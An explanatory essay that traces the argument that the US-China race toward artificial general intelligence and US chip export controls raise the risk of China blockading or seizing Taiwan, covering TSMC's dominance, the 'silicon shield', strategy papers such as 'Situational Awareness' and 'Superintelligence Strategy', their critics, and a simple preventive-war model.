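# The argument that the AGI race and chip controls raise the risk of China moving on Taiwan

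## Taiwan's chip factories and the US chip controls, to 2023

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that would match people across most intellectual work, though definitions vary. Companies in the United States and China are trying to build it, and many people in politics and the industry call this a race between the two countries. Progress depends heavily on computing power, which comes from specialised chips. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all of the best ones, mostly in Taiwan, which China's government claims. Since October 2022 the US government has restricted China's access to those chips. Some analysts argue that the race and the restrictions together give Beijing a new reason to blockade or seize Taiwan.

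This argument reverses an older one. For years the common view was that the chip factories protected Taiwan, because a war would cut off everyone's chip supply, including China's.

### Beijing's claim and the ways to press it

The dispute goes back to the Chinese civil war. The Communists won the mainland and founded the People's Republic in 1949, and the Nationalist government retreated to Taiwan. The People's Republic has never governed the island, but every Chinese leader since Mao Zedong has made unification a central goal (Bloomberg Economics, 2026). A Chinese law of March 2005 allows "non-peaceful means" as a last resort. Taiwan is now a democracy of 23 million people. Most tell pollsters that they are Taiwanese rather than Chinese, and most prefer the present arrangement to either unification or a formal declaration of independence.

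The United States cut official ties with Taipei in 1979 to establish them with Beijing. Since then, under a policy of "strategic ambiguity", it has avoided saying whether its forces would defend the island. Donald Trump suggested during his 2024 campaign that Taiwan should "pay insurance" for its defence, but in office he has returned, at least publicly, to strategic ambiguity.

Beijing could use roughly three levels of force against Taiwan. In a quarantine, China's coast guard would stop and inspect some ships bound for Taiwan, perhaps under a new customs rule, and Beijing would call it law enforcement. In a blockade, the navy and air force would close the sea and air routes to most or all traffic. An invasion would involve missile strikes followed by a landing. Bloomberg Economics gives both an invasion and a total blockade a low probability, and thinks the most likely course over the next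 five years is more pressure short of a major crisis.

### How an AI chip is made

American firms lead in chip design, the first stage of making a chip. Nvidia, the American company that dominates AI chips, designs its products but owns no factory to make them. According to *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Varadarajan, Koch-Weser and colleagues, 2024), American firms earned 51% of the world's revenue from chip design in 2022, and 68% of the revenue from design software and the reusable blocks of circuitry that designers license.

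A fabrication plant, or "fab", then builds the circuits on a disc of silicon in hundreds of steps. For the finest patterns, it needs machines that print with extreme ultraviolet light, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. Many of the specialty chemicals come from Japan.

Packaging then joins the finished pieces of silicon to each other and to memory. Nvidia's Blackwell chips contain two large computing dies and eight stacks of memory, according to I-Connect007, a trade publication. In late 2025, TSMC did this kind of packaging only in Taiwan, so the first Blackwell silicon from its new Arizona plant still had to go to Taiwan before anyone could use it. A partner's packaging plant in Arizona should open in 2027 or 2028.

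Most articles say that Taiwan makes 90% of the world's most advanced chips, and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said 97% in January 2026. Mickle says in *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored*, an investigation for the New York Times, that Bessent slightly overstated the industry's estimates. The 90% figure probably comes from a 2021 report by the Semiconductor Industry Association, which put 92% of capacity below 10 nanometres in Taiwan and 8% in South Korea. (Smaller nanometre labels mark newer generations of technology.) Later estimates of Taiwan's share are lower. Industry data in Tom's Hardware's *Taiwanese research firm says TSMC will maintain foundry lead* give South Korea 31% of that category in 2022, which leaves Taiwan about 69%, and Bloomberg Economics uses 62% for the most advanced logic chips, based on 2024 capacity. TSMC also has competitors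 at the frontier. Intel and Samsung both brought 2-nanometre products to market in early 2026, before TSMC did, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026).

For AI chips, though, the high figure is about right. Taipei Times (2026) reported in April that an annual survey of the field found TSMC makes nearly all cutting-edge AI chips. The company's lead in contract chipmaking overall has also been growing. It held a record 72.5% of that market in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). TSMC's expansion in Arizona has not yet changed the basic situation.

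### The silicon shield

Taiwan's leaders have sometimes called this dependence a "silicon shield". The idea is that Beijing will hold back from attacking because a war would stop the chips that Chinese industry needs, and that if it attacked anyway, the United States would come to Taiwan's aid because American industry needs them too. Belief in the shield has likely helped keep Taiwan's own military effort low, according to *Semiconductors are not a reason to defend Taiwan* (2024), a sceptical paper from Defense Priorities.

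The potential losses are certainly large. Bloomberg Economics estimated the fall in each economy's output in the first year of a US-China war over Taiwan, and in the first year of a full blockade without a war:

| Economy | War | Blockade |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 40% | 12.5% |
| China | 11% | 8.9% |
| United States | 6.6% | 3.2% |
| World | 9.6% | 5.3% |

The 40% for Taiwan is an assumption based on other modern wars. The war column also assumes that all trade between the United States and China ends, so much of China's 11% has nothing to do with Taiwanese chips. The blockade column is a better test of the shield because most of the damage there comes from the chip shortage, and China still loses nearly 9%. Mickle describes an earlier confidential study, written by the consulting firm McKinsey for American chipmakers in 2022, which estimated that China would lose 16% and the United States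 11% if Taiwan's chips stopped. In both studies China loses more than the United States, which makes sense because China assembles so much of the world's electronics.

But a large loss deters only a government that puts prosperity first. In 2021, American chip executives asked White House officials why Xi Jinping would take Taiwan if doing so would wreck China's economy. After Russia invaded Ukraine, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the executives that anyone who had doubted "autocrats taking on water for adventures" might want to reconsider. One case doesn't show what Xi would do, but it does show that a major government can be willing to accept such a loss.

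Beijing might also avoid most of the damage to itself. *Silicon Hegemon* (Collins and Erickson, 2023) describes a quarantine in 2027 that leaves the factories untouched. China holds live-fire exercises around the island and makes ships stop at Chinese ports for inspection. Xi personally promises TSMC's customers and suppliers safe passage for chips and for the coal and gas that power the fabs. Other shippers stay away because their insurers are frightened. Food and fuel run down, TSMC's market value falls from $700 billion to $300 billion, and a Chinese state-backed buyer offers to purchase 51% of the company in a deal that includes safe passage for all traffic. Washington would have to decide whether to fire the first shot over a customs inspection. Collins and Erickson call this a low-probability scenario, and the purchase seems to be its least plausible part. The quarantine itself is harder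 to dismiss, because the shield depends on the threat of a chip shortage and a quarantine need not cause one.

Pham and Scholten (2026), in *The Chain of Peace*, an article for the security website War on the Rocks, defend a revised version of the shield. They agree that trade alone deters little, since Russia found other buyers for its energy. They argue that attackers are deterred by dependence on chokepoints, meaning inputs that they can neither replace nor capture. If TSMC could make its chips from Taiwanese inputs alone, China would have an incentive to invade and seize it. In their view, Taiwan is protected because TSMC relies on imports from countries that China would not control.

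The peer-reviewed study behind the article, *Complex global value chains and economic interdependence* (2026), compared international crises to see which combinations of conditions went with escalation. It concluded that complex supply chains have a pacifying effect on the whole. That gives some support, but it is hard to think of a past crisis that centred on a product as concentrated as advanced chips, so the case for Taiwan depends mainly on the reasoning. Pham and Scholten say the deterrent works best against full-scale conflict, though they think it could extend to blockades if governments signalled clearly what would bring retaliation.

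### The October 2022 controls

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted what China could buy and what it could make. The announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), required licences for certain high-performance computing chips and for goods bound for Chinese supercomputers. It also required them for equipment going to any factory in China that made chips beyond set thresholds:

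- logic chips with three-dimensional transistors at 16 or 14 nanometres or below;
- DRAM, the working memory of computers, at 18 nanometres or less;
- flash storage chips with 128 layers or more.

Chinese-owned factories faced a "presumption of denial". Americans needed a licence to give such factories any help. The rules also covered some chips that foreign companies made outside the United States, so the United States could restrict what a factory in Taiwan sold to a customer in Shanghai.

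The Bureau justified the rules by citing the chips' use in weapons, military planning and surveillance. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2022) told its clients that, at a briefing a week later, the Bureau also linked the rules to Sullivan's stated aim of keeping "as large of a lead as possible" in key technologies. Another law firm, Gibson Dunn, called the result "an effective embargo" in *United States Creates New Export Controls on China for Semi-Conductor Manufacturing Technology* (2022).

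The first form of the worry is that the controls weaken the shield, which rests on the threat that China would lose Taiwan's chips. A country that already can't buy the best of them has less to lose if the supply stops. A stoppage would also hurt the United States more, relative to China, than before, because American AI companies would still depend on Taiwan while Chinese ones had been forced to manage without it. Pham and Scholten argue that the controls have pushed China to replace foreign components anyway, so it would lose less by escalating over Taiwan. A 2023 chapter from the Hoover Institution treated China's reliance on American and allied chip technology as a possible means of deterring it, but Washington can't very well threaten China in a crisis with a penalty it has already imposed.

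The controls probably haven't much reduced what China's economy as a whole stands to lose from moving on Taiwan. They covered a narrow band of products, and Chinese phone makers such as Xiaomi and Oppo still buy processors, most of them made by TSMC. Bloomberg Economics published its estimate of an 8.9% loss more than three years after the controls began, although its trade data are from 2022 and may miss some of the adjustment since. Washington has also let some restricted AI chips through again since 2025. So the worry is strong for AI chips but weak for chips in general, and how much it matters overall depends on how important AI is to Beijing compared with everything else.

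People looking for evidence of Chinese intentions often cite a speech by Chen Wenling on 30 May 2022. Chen was chief economist of the China Center for International Economic Exchanges, a research group under China's main economic planning agency. The post was senior but carried no authority over military policy. Chen said that if the West imposed "destructive sanctions" on China like those on Russia, "we must recover Taiwan" and, in the translation that The Japan Times (2022) printed, "we must seize TSMC". Another translation, in Chinascope's *China's Government Scholar*, has the milder "get hold of TSMC".

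The remark is also weaker evidence than it looks. It came four months before the October controls, and Chen called for seizing TSMC only if China faced sanctions on the scale of those against Russia. The longer report, AJOT's *Top economist urges China to seize TSMC if US ramps up sanctions*, pointed out that it was unclear how such sanctions would come before a seizure, since Western governments had imposed them on Russia only after it invaded Ukraine. Chen also complained that TSMC was moving factories to the United States. eeNews Europe's *China must seize TSMC if the US tightens sanctions, says economist* suggested that the speech might be a reply to an American military paper that had proposed destroying TSMC's fabs automatically if China invaded. The speech does show that someone close to government was talking about seizing TSMC by mid-2022.

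### Capturing the factories or denying them to others

China might gain very little by seizing TSMC. "Nobody can control TSMC by force," its chairman Mark Liu said in August 2022, because an invasion would leave the factory "not operable". The ultraviolet machines come from ASML, with light sources and optics from Germany, and need constant maintenance and a supply of parts. ASML and TSMC can reportedly disable them remotely. Engineers might flee or refuse to work, and Collins and Erickson point out that the process is so exacting that even a little "quiet quitting" could ruin output. Yadav and Reason, who examined Taiwan's options for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, doubt that Taiwan would blow up its own fabs, or that threatening to do so would stop Beijing. They think subtle sabotage is more credible, such as tampering with the photomasks, the patterned plates that carry a chip's design.

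This reassurance is weakest in assuming that the suppliers' governments would sustain a cut-off, which would hurt every economy that uses TSMC's chips. Collins and Erickson think it very plausible that American allies, and powerful interests inside the United States, would resist cutting off supplies to a Chinese-owned TSMC. Yadav and Reason also doubt that sanctions would hold. A captured TSMC might therefore keep operating with difficulty, perhaps well behind the frontier, and could still be valuable to a country short of AI chips.

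These obstacles all protect against capture, but a government might instead want to deny the chips to its rival, and disabling the factories would do that as well as capturing them intact. A blockade could do it without damaging any machines. Remote switches and sabotage don't protect against denial, because using them would also cut off the United States' supply. The interlocking supply chain that Pham and Scholten describe does little to prevent denial except through the losses China would share, and the controls have already reduced those losses for AI chips.

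The obvious historical comparison is Japan in 1941. That summer the United States cut off the oil that Japan's navy and economy ran on, and in December Japan attacked, then seized the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies. This fits the theory of the political scientist Dale Copeland, whom Pham and Scholten cite, that heavy dependence on trade makes war more likely when leaders expect to lose access to it. Such a war is preventive, begun because a state expects its position to be worse later. Unlike the oil fields Japan seized, though, captured fabs may give China nothing. Japan was also burning through its reserves, whereas chips already in a Chinese data centre keep working, and Chinese labs can train on older types at a higher cost. New chips are, however, harder than oil to stockpile or replace, because switching to another supplier can mean redesigning software and certifying it again,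 as Chatham House's *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage* (2026) explains.

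## 2024 to early 2025: two strategy papers link Taiwan to the AGI race

Japan's leaders went to war in 1941 over oil. In 2024 some writers on AI began to describe something a government might fear far more, which was another country building superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks) first. If that country could then dominate all the others, estimates of lost output would understate the importance of Taiwan's chip factories. Two strategy papers, from June 2024 and March 2025, connected Taiwan to this race. Each discusses Taiwan only briefly, and neither argues that the chip controls make a war more likely.

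### "Situational Awareness" and the year 2027

The first paper was *Situational Awareness* (2024), a book-length essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee. It called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". Aschenbrenner thought that if computing power and algorithms kept improving at their steady rate for a few more years, AI systems would be able to do an AI researcher's job. Hundreds of millions of copies could then compress a decade of algorithmic progress into about a year, and superintelligence would follow.

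He discusses Taiwan at the end of his chapter on China. He notes an "eerie convergence" between forecasts of AGI and forecasts of a Chinese invasion, both around 2027, and expects it to grow stronger as the world starts to take AGI seriously. He compares Taiwan to a Berlin that held most of the world's uranium in 1960. He thinks it quite possible that the last stage of the race will take place during a world war.

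The AGI date, though, is a forecast of an event, while the Taiwan date is a reported deadline for China's forces to be able to invade. Aschenbrenner writes in a parenthesis that China will be "ready to invade" by 2027, with a question mark, and links to a March 2024 Bloomberg story about the American view that China was on track to be ready by then. William Burns, then director of the CIA, had said in February 2023 that Xi Jinping had told the military to be ready by 2027, but that this didn't mean Xi had decided to invade in that year or any other. The year is also the centenary of China's army, which probably explains the date better than anything to do with AI. Meeting the deadline might remove one obstacle to an invasion, but the closeness of the two dates isn't evidence either way about whether Beijing connects AGI with Taiwan.

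The Berlin comparison is more useful than the dates. West Berlin in 1960 was a Western outpost deep inside Soviet-controlled territory. Both sides already had reasons to fight over it, and uranium would have added another. But an invader could still use captured uranium, so the comparison better fits a China that wants to deny chips to the United States than one that hopes to run TSMC's plants itself.

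Aschenbrenner explains in a footnote to the same passage why anyone would strike first. While several countries race, he writes, there will be a "limited window" before one of them gains a permanent lead. The others will have a big incentive to disable its "superintelligence clusters" before it can use them to develop, say, an impenetrable missile defence. These clusters are the data centres where companies train and run AI. The ones he has in mind are not in Taiwan, and he wants America's built at home. He doesn't say that China would attack Taiwan to stop American AI. A reader could infer this because Taiwan's factories supply the clusters, but the inference is seriously weakened if the window is short, since a blockade would leave the existing clusters running.

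Taiwan's factories also play a limited part in his forecast for China. He thought electricity and construction would be the main limits on the largest clusters. China is good at both, and in the last decade it had built about as much new generating capacity as the United States has in total. He expected China to steal the key algorithms, because American labs guarded their secrets so badly. If China can catch up by building power stations and hacking labs, it has less need to seize TSMC. He called the export controls "an incredibly prescient move" and did not see them as a provocation.

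### "Superintelligence Strategy" and the sabotage ladder

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) was written by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group; Eric Schmidt, a former CEO of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They write that many analysts put a double-digit probability on China invading Taiwan within ten years, and that an invasion would hurt Western AI more than China's.

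A "double-digit" chance could be 10% or 50%. Over a decade, a 10% chance is about 1% a year, which is compatible with Bloomberg Economics' view that an invasion in the next five years is unlikely, but a 50% chance is too high to fit that view. The claim about who would suffer more has firmer support, since the export controls have already forced Chinese AI companies to manage with fewer of TSMC's chips. Hendrycks and colleagues don't blame the controls, though, and want officials to enforce them better and the United States to make more chips at home.

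Their best-known idea is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a name that echoes the "mutual assured destruction" of nuclear strategy. They claim that no major power would sit still while a rival used AI to make itself dominant. It would sabotage the rival's project, and the expectation of sabotage should discourage anyone from trying. They describe a ladder of measures, roughly as follows:

1. spying on the rival's project;
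2. covert sabotage, in which insiders tamper with the AI or with chip plants, or hackers quietly spoil its training;
3. open cyberattacks on data centres or the power stations that supply them;
4. physical attacks on data centres;
5. wider hostilities, including threats against assets that have nothing to do with AI.

Taiwan could become involved at two points on the ladder. The first is covert sabotage of chip plants, which could well happen at TSMC because it owns most of the plants that make America's best AI chips, though tampering by an insider is much less drastic than a blockade. The second is the last rung, which is vague enough to include almost anything, and Taiwan is the obvious place for Beijing to apply pressure. Other versions of the ladder come closer to a blockade. The extreme cases in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) include the destruction of AI chip supply chains.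 *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics of MAIM, argues that AI projects are vulnerable enough for deterrence to work, citing powerful states' ability to block the supply chains for the best AI hardware "for months or years". A blockade of Taiwan would have roughly that effect.

Hendrycks and colleagues come closest to the full argument when they discuss an American AI monopoly. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China had recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first. They object that the plan assumes China would accept a permanent and possibly fatal disadvantage. They think China would be more likely to take countermeasures, so the attempt to make America secure would lead to conflict. On this account, the race itself gives Beijing a motive for drastic action. An argument about Taiwan and chip controls would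 also have to show that Beijing would act against the island rather than data centres, and that the controls make it feel closer to defeat.

### A commanding lead or mutual vulnerability

The two papers recommend nearly opposite policies. Aschenbrenner wants the United States and its allies to have a "healthy lead" of perhaps two years. He argues that this would let America use some of the lead to work on safety, whereas a lead of only two months would force it to rush through the most dangerous stage of development. He considers a treaty between equals fanciful, because both sides will be tempted to cheat if a few months' advantage is decisive. He contrasts this with the nuclear agreements of the 1980s, which left each side with thousands of warheads, so that secretly building more would have gained little. In his plan, the United States would offer China non-interference and a share of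 the benefits in exchange for accepting limits, but only once it was clear that the United States would win.

The deal's timing is a problem because, by the logic of Aschenbrenner's footnote, China has the strongest reason to attack when it can see that it will lose. Aschenbrenner is aware of this, since the deal is partly meant to avoid "last-ditch military attempts" at sabotage. But it requires Beijing to trust a promise of non-interference from a country that it could no longer resist.

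Hendrycks and colleagues propose to avoid that moment altogether by having each side leave the other able to disrupt its most dangerous projects, so that neither faces sudden and permanent defeat. That seems better for Taiwan, as long as Beijing believes it can stop an American project by means short of war. Their advice on chips is harder to reconcile with this plan. Moving production to the United States would make American AI less vulnerable to a blockade, which would help deter one, but it would also remove one way China could interfere. They can reply that the data centres would still be exposed to interference.

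### Critics of the race framing

Both papers assume that governments will compete for superintelligence once they understand what it is. Critics had already argued that talk of a race helps bring one about. In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the risks of the race narrative from those of an actual race, and listed cutting corners on safety and a higher chance of conflict among the dangers. Ó hÉigeartaigh has since written a chapter, "The most dangerous fiction", on the rhetoric and reality of the race.

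Political scientists call this mechanism a security dilemma. One government takes a step to protect itself, another sees a threat and responds, and the response seems to confirm the first government's fears. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) apply the idea to the United States and China. They say that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and they urge Washington to avoid provoking it. If they are right, an American project to win the race could push China into racing.

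This can't be the full explanation. Aschenbrenner expected China's leaders to take AGI seriously because of AI's capabilities and revenue, regardless of what Americans called the competition. Companies were also competing hard for their own reasons. The framing probably has its largest effect on what governments think is at stake. A government that expects to lose its independence might consider a war, while one that expects to come second in a profitable industry will subsidise its own firms.

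*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that racing to build superintelligence makes no sense even under the racers' own assumptions. If superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and governments are rational and know this, China would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack it before it was finished. If Chinese spies got into the project, the US would lose its lead, but keeping them out would give China more reason to use force. The paper adds that losing control of an AI strong enough to defeat any army would be catastrophic, and that whoever did control it could overpower American democracy.

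Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war. China might not understand what superintelligence means, but then there would be no rival to race against. The project might stay secret, which is unlikely given its size. Or China might think it could win, which requires a race so close that nobody has time for safety. Katzke and Futerman don't develop the connection between this last possibility and chip controls, but the better the controls work, the less hope China has of winning.

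They model the choice as a "trust dilemma", in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does too. In their example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, apparently by mistake, since holding back would then be best whatever the other side did.) If *p* is the probability that the other side holds back, the expected payoff is 10*p* for holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, for racing. Holding back is therefore better whenever *p* is above 1/9, or about 11%, so on these numbers even rather suspicious governments should cooperate.

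But the result depends almost entirely on the value of 2 assigned to winning alone. If winning alone were worth 9, each side would need to be more than 50% confident that the other wouldn't race. If it were worth more than 10, racing would always be better. Katzke and Futerman keep the figure low because they think the winner would probably face war, lose control of its AI or lose its democracy. Aschenbrenner thinks a winner with a healthy lead could avoid those outcomes, and game theory can't settle this main disagreement.

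Katzke and Futerman name chip plants as well as data centres among the likely targets of an attack on an American project. They also suggest that an attacker might hope to keep the war limited, which would be easier if it struck plants in Taiwan rather than data centres in Texas. Rendall and colleagues link the race to Taiwan directly, writing that it would raise the chance of a crisis in the Taiwan Strait "tipping over into war". They give the point only a couple of sentences, and they doubt that preventive war is likely in general. They argue that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they find it hard to imagine a state attacking a nuclear power over something that looks harmless. They think this could change if the rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

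### Objections to MAIM and what they mean for Taiwan

Most critics of MAIM doubt that China would carry out the threats. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that an attack on an American data centre could start a nuclear war, and that the 2018 US nuclear policy left open a nuclear response even to a severe cyberattack. China might rather risk American dominance than a nuclear war. It might also doubt that the US would become dominant, since China was only about six months behind and could probably steal the leading models.

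The first part of this objection isn't very reassuring for Taiwan. If data centres on American soil are too dangerous to attack, a government that still wants to slow American AI may look for a target outside the United States, and a coast guard quarantine of Taiwan carries less immediate danger of nuclear war than a missile strike on Virginia. The main drawback is that a quarantine would work slowly, because the chips already in use would keep running. David Abecassis, another critic, argues that AI systems that do all their own research might reach superintelligence within days or weeks, in which case a blockade would come far too late. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections suggest this would take months to years. Over several years, a blockade could make a large difference. The argument that Beijing would move on Taiwan to stop American AI therefore depends on AI progress being fast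 enough to frighten China but slow enough for a chip shortage to matter.

Other objections concern red lines. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, and Wildeford and Delaney worry that the United States could advance in steps too small for any one to justify an attack. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that rivals can't see each other's progress well enough for deterrence to work. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that fully automated AI research is a usable red line, and that deterrence often works without precise ones. For example, no rival has tested exactly how large a cyberattack on the American power grid would bring retaliation.

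In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary from the research organisation RAND, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) warn that a government with poor intelligence might attack too early. They also ask why the threat of attack would deter anyone, since a country that stops its own project loses about as much as one whose project a rival destroys. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that even a country determined to race would have to spend heavily on protection. They also say that any race to superintelligence creates the danger of attacking too early, not MAIM in particular.

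That is a reasonable defence of MAIM, but it concedes that the race could lead to war. They write that without cooperation between rational states "escalation is unavoidable", and that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer "outright preventive war" if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models. The same reasoning would apply to China if the export controls left it far enough behind.

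Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* later estimated the odds. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60% chance that it would then sabotage American AI enough to delay it by six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplied together, these give about a 25% chance that MAIM works as described. They also imply a 17% chance that China sabotages American AI and the United States doesn't back down. These figures are one researcher's guesses, and none of the forms of sabotage he lists, from cyberattacks to nuclear explosions high above the United States, involves Taiwan. He mentions the island only to say that attacks on AI sites in the United States would seem "less outlandish" if fighting over Taiwan had already begun, which suggests that a war over Taiwan could lead to such attacks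 even if AI hadn't caused it.

Two of the researchers behind the RAND commentary have also suggested ways to make AI projects harder to cripple. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threats. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) calls for an AI industry that could survive an attack, much as nuclear forces that could survive a first strike made the Cold War more stable. For Taiwan, this would mean larger stocks of chips and more factories elsewhere, so that Beijing would gain less from a blockade. But such factories take years to build, and American AI would still depend on the island until they were ready.

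## 2025: the full argument and the objections to it

*Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, by Aidan Powers-Riggs and Sam Bresnick, is the fullest statement of the case that the AI race endangers Taiwan. The national security website Lawfare published it in August 2025. American AI's dependence on Taiwan until new factories open is central to its argument. Powers-Riggs works at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and Bresnick works at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

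Their argument has five premises:

1. Advanced AI might give one country a decisive economic and military advantage, or leaders might believe that it will.
2. The United States has a narrow lead, which it owes largely to chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan.
3. Export controls keep the best of those chips from China, which weakens the silicon shield.
4. If Chinese leaders came to think they were falling behind for good, they might try to slow American AI, as Washington has tried to slow China's.
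5. A move on Taiwan would do the most damage to American AI while TSMC's plants there are still essential. That damage will shrink as TSMC builds in Arizona, so Beijing has a reason to act before then.

They doubt that the United States will gain meaningful independence from Taiwan's chip industry before 2030. They also note that the Communist Party congress in late 2027 may be Xi Jinping's last as leader, and that the United States and Taiwan both hold presidential elections in 2028. Those dates could make a crisis more likely for reasons unrelated to chips.

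The two researchers say twice that politics will remain Beijing's main motive. They present AI as an additional incentive, since moving on Taiwan would let China pursue two goals at once. They also give reasons for Xi to hold back, including high youth unemployment, a property slump, and corruption scandals in an army with little combat experience.

They have good evidence that the chip shortage hurts China. The head of Huawei's cloud business admitted in 2024 that China faced "limited computing power", and the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had to delay a model because it lacked chips. But they also put the leading Chinese labs only a few months behind the American ones, so their argument depends on a forecast that the gap will widen as new generations of American chips arrive.

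### Who blamed the controls

Ben Thompson had made much the same case in February 2025 in *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness*, published in his technology newsletter, Stratechery, and he blamed the controls more directly. He argued that the controls had made China less dependent on Taiwan while the American AI industry became more dependent on it. He thought time had favoured Beijing until then, because its military and industrial strength grew every year relative to America's. But if the United States was now developing AI with military uses and denying China the chips to match it, he wrote, "the prudent course is to move sooner rather than later".

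Thompson wanted Washington to let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's best chips and let Huawei have its own chips made at TSMC. He also wanted tighter restrictions on chipmaking machines, so that China would need Taiwan more. He accepted that this would "unleash" Chinese AI. The plan seems to need more trust than Beijing is likely to have. Having already lost access once, Beijing might see renewed dependence as a trap, and on Copeland's theory that would make war more likely.

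The technology analyst Paul Triolo made a similar argument in *A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in The Cairo Review. If Beijing believed that American companies were nearing AGI with chips from TSMC, he wrote, it might take action against Taiwan "that it would not otherwise have considered". He blamed this risk on the controls and the belief that the first country to reach AGI wins. But Triolo also thinks the controls have largely failed to stop Chinese companies from keeping pace. If so, Beijing has less to fear, unless its leaders underrate their own companies or expect the controls to do more damage later.

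Others agreed about the danger and wanted tighter controls. At a congressional hearing in September 2025, the economist Samuel Hammond said that a Chinese takeover of Taiwan would cause a "global depression", and urged Congress to keep more chips from China. Defense One's *How the rapid pace of AI connects to China’s threats toward Taiwan* concluded that China's leaders might accept a depression in exchange for a lasting advantage in AI. That is a much stronger claim than the Lawfare article's, because delaying American AI is much easier than gaining a lasting lead over it, especially if the captured factories don't run.

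### The decision as an inequality

A government deciding on preventive war compares attacking now with what it expects if it waits. Karl Mueller of RAND makes this point in his chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, where he too cites Japan in 1941. A simple version of the logic is that Beijing attacks if

*pV* + *G* − *C* > *W*

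Here *p* is the chance of success, *V* is the value of holding Taiwan, *G* is the gain from slowing American AI, *C* is the cost of the war and *W* is the value of waiting. *G* isn't multiplied by *p* because even a failed invasion would probably stop Taiwan's chip factories. The chip controls lower *C*, since China has fewer chips to lose. Fear of an American lead lowers *W* and raises *G*.

The following numbers are invented. Let *p* = 0.5, *V* = 100, *G* = 10 and *W* = 20. Then suppose that the controls cut *C* by 5 and fear cuts *W* by 30, to −10, which means that Beijing expects to end up worse off than it is today. (*G* stays at 10 for simplicity.)

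| Original cost of war | Before: attacking vs waiting | After: attacking vs waiting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | −60 vs 20 | −55 vs −10 | Beijing holds back both times |
| 70 | −10 vs 20 | −5 vs −10 | The change tips Beijing into attacking |

With these numbers, the change affects Beijing's decision only if the war would originally have cost between 40 and 75. Beijing would have attacked anyway if the cost were below 40, and would still hold back if it were above 75. So AI and the controls can cause a war only if Beijing is already fairly close to starting one. Fear accounts for 30 of the 35 points by which the balance moves. That split is an assumption, but a reasonable one, because the controls have done little to change what a war would cost China's whole economy.

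The example also assumes that attacking removes all the danger that makes waiting look bad. If it removed only a third, Beijing would still lose the other 20 points after going to war. Attacking would then be worth −25 in the second case, well below the −10 for waiting, and Beijing would hold back.

In RAND's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) studied these pressures in more detail. They worked through three scenarios and judged the probability of war low in absolute terms. The newsletter Import AI quotes the revised version's four variables, which roughly match the terms above: the expected shift in power, how well each preventive option would work, its drawbacks, and whether leaders think conflict is inevitable. The danger is greatest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and lasting, decisive military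 advantages.

Burdette and Demelash also judged, from scenarios because nobody has data on AGI monopolies, that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. This counts against the argument about Taiwan, because the United States seems more likely than China to have such a monopoly first, and its targets would be in China. However, an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), describes a report by the think tank CNAS as suggesting strikes to stop China from reaching AGI first. If Beijing took such ideas seriously, it would see waiting as a worse option.

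### Do China's leaders expect AGI?

If most of the pressure comes from fear, the argument depends heavily on what Chinese leaders think about AI. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick call it debatable whether Xi believes AGI is imminent, and say Beijing may be betting that the excitement is overblown. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) calls the race a "powerful, yet misleading narrative" and argues that China's AI strategy serves long-term development. In April 2025 the Politburo, a group of top Communist Party leaders, held its first study session on AI since 2018. Xi stressed self-reliance, practical applications and domestic chips, according to the state media summary in CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo*.

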